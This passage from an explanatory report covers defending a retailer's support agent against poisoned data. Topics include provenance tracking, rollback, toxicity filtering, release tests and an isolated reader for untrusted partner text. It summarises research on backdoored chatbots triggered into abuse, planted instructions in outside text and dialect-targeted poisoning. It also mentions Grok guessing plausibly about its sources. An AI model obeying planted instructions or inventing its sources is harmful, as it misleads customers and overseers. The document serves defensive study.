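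He and Yu tested their program on 24 cases. Releasing the claim without qualification would have been wrong in 19 of them and right in the other five. A simple rule that accepted everything in storage released all 19 bad claims, and a rule based on source labels released 18. The full system blocked 17 of the 19 and replaced the other two with a statement that the records disagreed. It also released all five good claims.

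The researchers acknowledge that this tests whether the program follows its own rules. They wrote the cases themselves, and the test didn't involve a language model. The comparison with source labels is also a little unfair, because 12 of the 19 bad claims involved problems that source labels aren't meant to catch, such as access rights, expired permissions, or conflicting or outdated records. The researchers say that a simpler method that was equally safe and useful would count against their design. Source labels combined with expiry dates might be worth trying.

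### When a model rewrites its sources

A source label can stay with a text as long as software only copies the text. When a language model combines twelve conversations into one article, it doesn't reliably show which conversation each sentence came from, and the article's hash matches none of the conversations. If someone asks the model where it got a detail such as a deadline, it may give a plausible guess, as Grok did when people asked about its own faults.

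The cautious solution is to give the output the labels of everything the model read:

labels(output) = labels(x₁) ∪ labels(x₂) ∪ … ∪ labels(xₙ)

The output then also gets the lowest trust level among its inputs. This accounts for every source on record, but low trust levels spread quickly. If a tenth of the retailer's records come from the partner and a tool summarizes 20 random records at a time, the chance that a summary includes at least one of the partner's records is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. After a few rounds of summarizing, nearly everything in the agent's memory would count as untrusted, and staff could no longer learn anything from the label.

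If the retailer also forbids the agent to act on untrusted text, the agent can't do its job. Qu and colleagues discuss this problem for CaMeL and a similar design called Fides, which both stop outside text from influencing which tools the agent uses. These agents struggle when their next step depends on what a tool returns. Support agents are often in this situation. For example, the right response to a missing parcel depends on what the delivery partner says.

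One option is to let the agent read untrusted data but control where the data can go. Qu and colleagues want software to mark sensitive data when the agent reads them, keep the marks across sessions, and block the data from reaching unauthorized destinations. The retailer could treat untrusted data the same way, allowing the partner's reply in an answer to the customer but not in the agent's notes on company policy. Somebody has to write these rules for each tool. Qu and colleagues consider that impractical for agents with many third-party tools, but a retailer with about ten could probably do it.

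An agent can also trust a source on some subjects but not others. In Qu and colleagues' scheme, a user who tells an agent to follow an outside recipe authorizes only what the recipe covers. The retailer could similarly trust the partner on where a parcel is but not on when a customer may claim a refund.

Facts such as dates and amounts can stay in separate fields that a program copies without rewording, which preserves their labels. He and Yu favour fields and fixed templates because claims in ordinary sentences are harder to check. If the agent writes, "Since your claim period has ended, would you like a discount code?", the false deadline is only implied, and a program looking for explicit claims could miss it.

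Provenance labels are useful even when the text looks clean. In the experiment by Wang, Goyal and colleagues, a label would show that the harmless-looking summaries came from hostile discussions, which readers can't tell from the wording.

### Tracing a bad source

Suppose that on 30 September the partner admits that its chatbot has been giving the wrong deadline since 8 September. Without records, the retailer's staff could only search for "24 hours". They would find harmless sentences such as "We reply within 24 hours" and miss "Tell us by the next day." With records, they can follow the links forward from the source *s* and collect every item *v* that depends on it:

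Affected(s) = {v : a chain of links leads from s to v}

The result might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

| Affected items | What staff do |
|---|---|
| 30,000 conversations in the updates of 14, 21 and 28 September | Block them from search and training, and keep a locked copy for the investigation |
| 3 help articles | Withdraw them and write new ones from the returns policy |
| 412 memory notes | Remove 380 and keep 32 that have another valid source |
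| Models 37, 38 and 39, each fine-tuned in one of those updates | Return to model 36, from 7 September |
| 150 refusals of refunds | Contact the customers |

The 32 remaining notes follow a rule from He and Yu. The system records which combinations of sources are enough to support each claim. When staff revoke a source, a claim keeps its support only if at least one of these combinations has no revoked source. A note that a customer wants evening deliveries can stay if she also said so in an email to the retailer. The system adds the revocation to the record without erasing the history, so staff can still explain why the agent gave a customer the wrong deadline.

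Staff should block the bad items before deleting anything, because they may need the originals to reproduce the fault. An append-only database makes deletion difficult, but the NSA, CISA and the FBI accept that firms may sometimes have to remove old material. The retailer can store customers' words separately and keep only identifiers, hashes and links in the permanent record. It can then delete a conversation and still know which articles used it.

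There is little evidence on how well such a clean-up works. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents. Their list of safeguards includes cleaning memory, removing poisoned documents and notifying others who may be affected. They found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack, but only 278 of these (42%) included a direct assessment, and strong protection was uncommon. These figures cover every kind of safeguard, so they don't show how many clean-up methods anyone has tested.

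### Why the old model has to go

The retailer can't repair models 37 to 39 by deleting the 30,000 conversations. Each training step changes the weights *w* according to

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η g(wₜ, bₜ)

where *bₜ* is the small batch of examples in step *t*, *g* is the direction in which the prediction error grows fastest, and η controls the size of the step. After training, the weights no longer depend on whether the examples still exist.

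To remove the effects of a bad batch exactly, staff still need to retrain from an earlier copy of the model. They can use the provenance record to find the last clean copy and the examples to leave out. Saving the bad batch's adjustment and subtracting it later would leave its effects on later steps in place. If the false deadline was in step 100, for example, the program calculated the adjustment in step 101 from weights that step 100 had already changed, and the same is true of every step after that.

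The agencies' advice on secure deletion covers wiping storage drives, so it doesn't help with this. Their advice to track the training data behind each generation of models is more useful. If the retailer trained a cheaper chatbot on model 38's replies, that chatbot is affected too, even if the retailer never trained it on the partner's log.

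## Checking data before and after an update

Returning to model 36 would cost the retailer three weeks of new product information, so it would much rather stop bad records before they reach the agent. That takes several checks, because a rude sentence, a false deadline and a planted trigger phrase have little in common. Suppose next Monday's batch again has 100,000 records, and 2,000 of them are abusive. (The sizes in this example are invented.)

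### Sources, formats and copies

The easiest check is a list of permitted sources. A program accepts the retailer's own conversations and the partner's log, and rejects a forum that somebody added to the web crawler last week. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar practice for tools. Some developers keep a directory of vetted tools, and firms can test anything else in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, before giving it real data. For example, the retailer could spend a week asking a new courier's chatbot about invented parcels. But a list of permitted sources doesn't catch errors that come from those sources, and the delivery partner was on the list the whole time its chatbot was giving out the wrong deadline.

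Next, the program checks that each record is correctly formatted, with a valid date, a known type of speaker and a message of reasonable length. This catches broken exports and web code pasted into a message, but not "deadline: 24 hours", because that entry is correctly formatted.

The program then looks for copies. Weeks and colleagues compared planted insults by the longest stretch of text that two of them shared:

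overlap(a, b) = length of the longest shared stretch / length of the shorter text

"Only an idiot needs help descaling a kettle" and the same sentence about a toaster are near-copies, sharing seven of their eight words (an overlap of 0.875). Removing near-copies would have weakened the attack that worked best on BlenderBot in Virginia Tech's experiments. With abuse in 30% of threads, BlenderBot's backdoor worked on 99.50% of messages containing the trigger when the planted insults were repetitive, but on only 2.18% when they were more varied. Removing near-copies would have helped DD-BART less, because varied insults worked on 89.62% of its trigger messages.

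Counting records per account catches some attacks that copy detection misses. If a competitor sends 500 reworded insults from five accounts, a limit of 20 records per account leaves at most 100, but the limit removes none of them if the competitor uses 500 accounts. Hundreds of real customers may also send nearly the same angry message in one afternoon after buying kettles from a faulty batch, so the program should hold bursts of similar messages for an employee to review instead of deleting them.

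### What the toxicity filter leaves behind

The toxicity classifier comes next. How much abuse remains depends on its recall *R* and on *F*, the share of clean records it wrongly rejects. With *A* abusive and *C* clean records, the abusive share of what the retailer keeps is

A(1 − R) / [A(1 − R) + C(1 − F)]

The second and third rows of the table use the two recall figures from the Virginia Tech experiment, for familiar and unfamiliar kinds of abuse. Both rows are based on the assumption that the filter rejects 1% of clean records.

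| Filter | Abusive records left | Clean records lost | Abusive share of what is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 0 | 2.00% |
| Recall 96.67%, false alarms 1% | 67 | 980 | 0.07% |
| Recall 70.05%, false alarms 1% | 599 | 980 | 0.61% |
| Recall 80.6%, false alarms 9.7% | 388 | 9,506 | 0.44% |

The last row uses rates from *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), which tested a range of models on the same items from seven safety benchmarks. About half the items were harmful. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrongly flagged 9.7% of the harmless items and missed 19.4% of the harmful ones. Many of the items are deliberately difficult, such as innocent questions that sound dangerous, so an ordinary support log would probably cause fewer false alarms, though 1% may still be optimistic.

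At GPT-5.4 mini's rates, the retailer would reject 11,118 records, and 85% of them would be harmless. The share is this high because the batch contains 49 harmless records for every abusive one. Even in the best case in the table, a third of the rejected records would be harmless.

The difference between 67 and 599 abusive records could be serious, because a share of 0.61% is not far below the 1% of threads that was enough to make the Virginia Tech chatbots abusive towards rude users. The filter also does not catch polite falsehoods or traits hidden in harmless-looking text.

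Weeks and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't require knowing in advance what kind of abuse to expect. A clean chatbot would calculate how probable each reply in the batch is, and an employee would review the least probable ones. They haven't tested this check, and it might also flag an unusually clever answer to a product question.

### Reading a sample

Nobody can read 97,000 records every Monday, but an employee can read 500 chosen at random from those that passed the filter. The chance of finding at least one abusive record is 29% if the filter worked as well as in the table's second row, and 95% if it missed an unfamiliar kind of abuse, as in the third row. One abusive record could therefore turn up even if the filter worked well, but the chance of finding three or more would then be only about 0.5%.

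People can also catch errors the classifier can't. If 300 of the records that passed give the wrong deadline for damaged parcels, a sample of 500 will include at least one of them 79% of the time. To spot the error, the person reading the sample has to know the returns policy and pay attention. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some people passively click through approvals, which creates an illusion of oversight. To test for this, the retailer could add a few known bad records to each sample and count how many the reader finds.

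A second sample should come from the records with the classifier's lowest confidence scores. Hu found that sending the least-confident half of the items to a person lowered the error rate on the rest, although the drop was much larger for some models than for others. All six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident, so the retailer shouldn't take a confidence score of 90% literally. Reviewing the 500 records with the lowest scores is safer than reviewing every record below a fixed score.

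### The release test

The retailer then trains a new version on the remaining records and keeps it away from customers. Staff write down which results will stop the release, then send the same messages to the new version and the current one. If they didn't set these limits first, they might be tempted to see three insults and decide that three is acceptable.

| Messages | Number | Stop the release if |
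|---|---|---|
| Polite questions | 3,000 | The new version gives any abusive reply |
| Hostile messages | 3,000 | The new version gives at least 15 more abusive replies than the old one |
| Questions about refunds and safety, each in 20 wordings | 500 | The new version gives any wrong answer |

The number of polite questions follows from the rate of abuse that the retailer wants to detect. If the new version gives an abusive reply with probability *p*, and the replies are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one,

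n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

With *p* at 0.1%, *n* is 2,995, or about 3,000. This assumes that somebody recognizes every abusive reply. If a classifier with 65.9% recall checks the replies instead, as at Virginia Tech, the retailer needs about 4,500 messages. The questions also have to vary because, as Reid and colleagues point out, language models are sensitive to small changes in wording.

The rule for polite questions is so strict that a version that insults only one polite customer in 10,000 would fail the test about a quarter of the time, so staff might want to rerun a failed test. They should first look for the cause and change something, because repeated attempts give worse versions more chances to pass. A version that insults one polite customer in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

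A rule that allows no abusive replies to hostile messages might block every release, since even the uncontaminated chatbots at Virginia Tech answered about 0.6% of such messages with abuse. At that rate, the old version would give about 18 abusive replies to about 3,000 hostile messages. If the new version is just as good, it has less than a 1% chance of exceeding the limit. If its true rate has risen to 1.6%, the test has about a 97% chance of detecting the increase.

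Some of the test messages should be in the dialects that customers use, with the results for each dialect counted separately. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, trained Llama models on slightly poisoned data. The models became significantly more toxic when the input was in African American Vernacular English but hardly changed when it was in standard American English, so a test only in standard English could have missed the increase.

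Finding a false policy takes far fewer test messages than finding a rare insult, because a model that has learned a wrong deadline, for example, will probably repeat it nearly every time someone asks. But no number of test messages will reveal a backdoor unless at least one contains the trigger phrase.

### The first customers, the output filter and the way back

The retailer can release a version that passes to a few customers first. If it handles 10,000 conversations a week and sends 5% of them to the new version, it gets 500 real conversations, including requests that no tester thought of. This is too few to find rare faults reliably. If abuse occurs in 0.1% of conversations, the chance of seeing any in a week is 39%. Reaching 3,000 conversations would take six weeks, and by then six more updates would be waiting.

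A small release is useful mainly because it limits the damage. If a fault lasted 16 hours, as Grok's did, it would affect about 950 conversations after a full release but only about 48 after a 5% release. A small release can also reveal common faults if staff measure the right outcomes. About ten of the 500 conversations would concern damaged parcels, and an agent that applies the 24-hour deadline would refuse seven or eight of those claims. Hardly any of these customers would complain, so staff have to compare refusals between the two versions.

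An *output filter* checks each reply before the customer sees it. It can catch an insult from any source, including a document or another chatbot. In the Virginia Tech version, the chatbot wrote 20 possible replies and the filter removed the toxic ones. If all 20 were toxic, the chatbot sent the least toxic one. In that case, a retailer should hand the conversation to an employee instead.

A classifier that filters both the training data and the replies will tend to miss the same insult twice. This may be why the reply filter barely helped DD-BART with ordinary abuse. It helped more with abuse reworded to evade filters, cutting DD-BART's response toxicity rate on abusive messages from 36.72% to 18.24%. A different classifier for the replies might do better, though polite but false replies would still get through.

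When all this fails, the retailer needs to go back to the old version quickly, which engineers call a *rollback*. Staff can use the old version they keep for tracing faults, if they also keep a copy of its memory and practise switching to it. The retailer should also decide in advance who may order a rollback and on what evidence, such as two confirmed insults to polite customers in one day.

A rollback removes the good parts of an update too. If Monday's batch included a safety recall for a kettle, staff have to add the recall to the old version by hand. A rollback also doesn't undo what the agent has already told customers, so staff still need the provenance records to find those customers.

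### An isolated reader for live text

None of the checks on the weekly batch apply to an answer that the partner's chatbot sends while a customer is waiting. For such text, the retailer can add an *isolated reader*. This is a second model that reads the outside text and rewrites it for the main agent. The reader has no tools and no memory, and it can't write to customers. In symbols,

z = R(x), a = M(q, z)

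where *x* is the partner's text, *R* the reader, *z* what the reader passes on, *q* the customer's question, *M* the main agent and *a* its reply or action. The partner's text can affect the main agent only through *z*.

The isolated reader may well obey an order in the text to refund every customer, but it cannot issue refunds. The Frontier Model Forum lists three capabilities that are especially dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The isolated reader has only exposure to untrusted content.

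The order could still reach the main agent if the reader writes free text, because a faithful summary of an order contains the order. The retailer can prevent this by limiting the reader to fixed fields. If the reader must choose one of five parcel statuses and one of 30 dates, *z* has only 150 possible values, and none of them can express "tell every customer to buy elsewhere". CaMeL achieves something similar by turning the user's request into a small program. An interpreter runs it, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about its use. These rules hold however persuasive the text is, while a classifier catches an attack only with a certain probability.

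Fixed fields don't keep out false data. A wrong delivery date, for example, is still one of the 150 permitted values, and a careful reader will copy it exactly. Slant is also hard to remove, because the reader has to decide which parts of a complaint matter and may soften or exaggerate them.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern, although they mostly tested related designs. Choi and colleagues tested defences that stopped nearly all planted instructions but were much worse at stopping outside data disguised as trusted data. Reichman and colleagues found that neutral rewriting helped only slightly. An isolated reader would also have passed along the tidy but false ratings that misled the financial agents in Wu and colleagues' study.

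The best remedy for the false deadline is to give the reader no field for refund deadlines, so that the agent has to take them from the retailer's own policy. The drawback is that some useful information, such as "left with the neighbour who has the red door", doesn't fit any field either.

### Whose messages the filter rejects

Losing 980 clean records out of 98,000 wouldn't matter much if the filter rejected them at random, but it probably doesn't.

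*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarizes the older evidence. In 2019, researchers found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech collections labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. The labels were partly at fault, because annotators marked fewer of these tweets as offensive when they knew the likely dialect. A 2021 test of four systems included *reclaimed* slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. The systems judged only about 18% to 40% of these uses correctly, though they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly.

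Commercial services had similar problems. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five of them in 2024. On one collection of long comments, Amazon's service wrongly flagged 7.5% of the harmless ones and Google's 58.4%. In another test, half of the 400 statements about Jewish people were harmless. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so at least 185 of its flags were wrong. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, and found that on average it scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English.

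Newer systems still make both kinds of error. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages. They used harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as a reply that quotes an insult to reject it, and hateful sentences without rude words. The table shows some results for two *guard models*, which are language models trained to judge whether text is safe.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
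|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both guards had their lowest false-alarm rates in Hindi, but they also missed far more of the hate in Hindi than in any other language, so false-alarm rates alone are misleading. Those rates would be much lower on ordinary support messages, since the researchers chose sentences that are easy to confuse with hate. Even people disagree about some of these sentences, and French annotators labelled 55% of the harmless ones in their language as hateful. The researchers also used the guards for something other than their intended purpose, which is to judge requests to AI models. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems.

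False alarms may have little effect on the agent's training for a dialect as a whole but a large effect for certain words. If the filter rejects most messages that contain a reclaimed slur, the agent has hardly any examples of friendly answers to such messages. False alarms do more harm when the retailer also filters live messages, because a customer with a broken kettle may get no answer.

Making the filter less sensitive would reduce false alarms but, as Sabadin and colleagues warn, it would also let through more abuse aimed at the same people. A retailer that trains its agent only on what staff wrote can do better by rejecting a record only if the employee's reply is abusive, however rude the customer's words seem.

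Staff can also measure false alarms separately for each dialect or language, but small samples are misleading. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages in each of ten groups. With 100 messages per group, the highest and lowest measured rates will still differ by an average of 9.2 percentage points by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that about 200 messages per group give an 80% chance of detecting a group whose rate is 10 points higher, and that detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. If a group has a higher rate, the retailer can send that group's flagged messages to someone who knows the dialect.

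### Which classifier to use

Perspective API, run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has been the standard tool for this job for years. The service will end on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective and considers what could replace it. Detoxify is free and open, but it covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and according to its documentation it scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name. With open guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the retailer can write its own definition of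 abuse, but must then word and test that definition carefully.

An unannounced change to the classifier can make a carefully chosen threshold unsuitable. When researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version of Perspective, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The retailer can avoid this problem by running an open model on its own computers and recording the version. If it uses an outside service, it should test it on the same few hundred labelled messages every Monday before filtering the new batch. Some of these messages should be long, with the insult at the end, because Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its documentation didn't mention. An angry customer's description of a faulty kettle may be longer than that.
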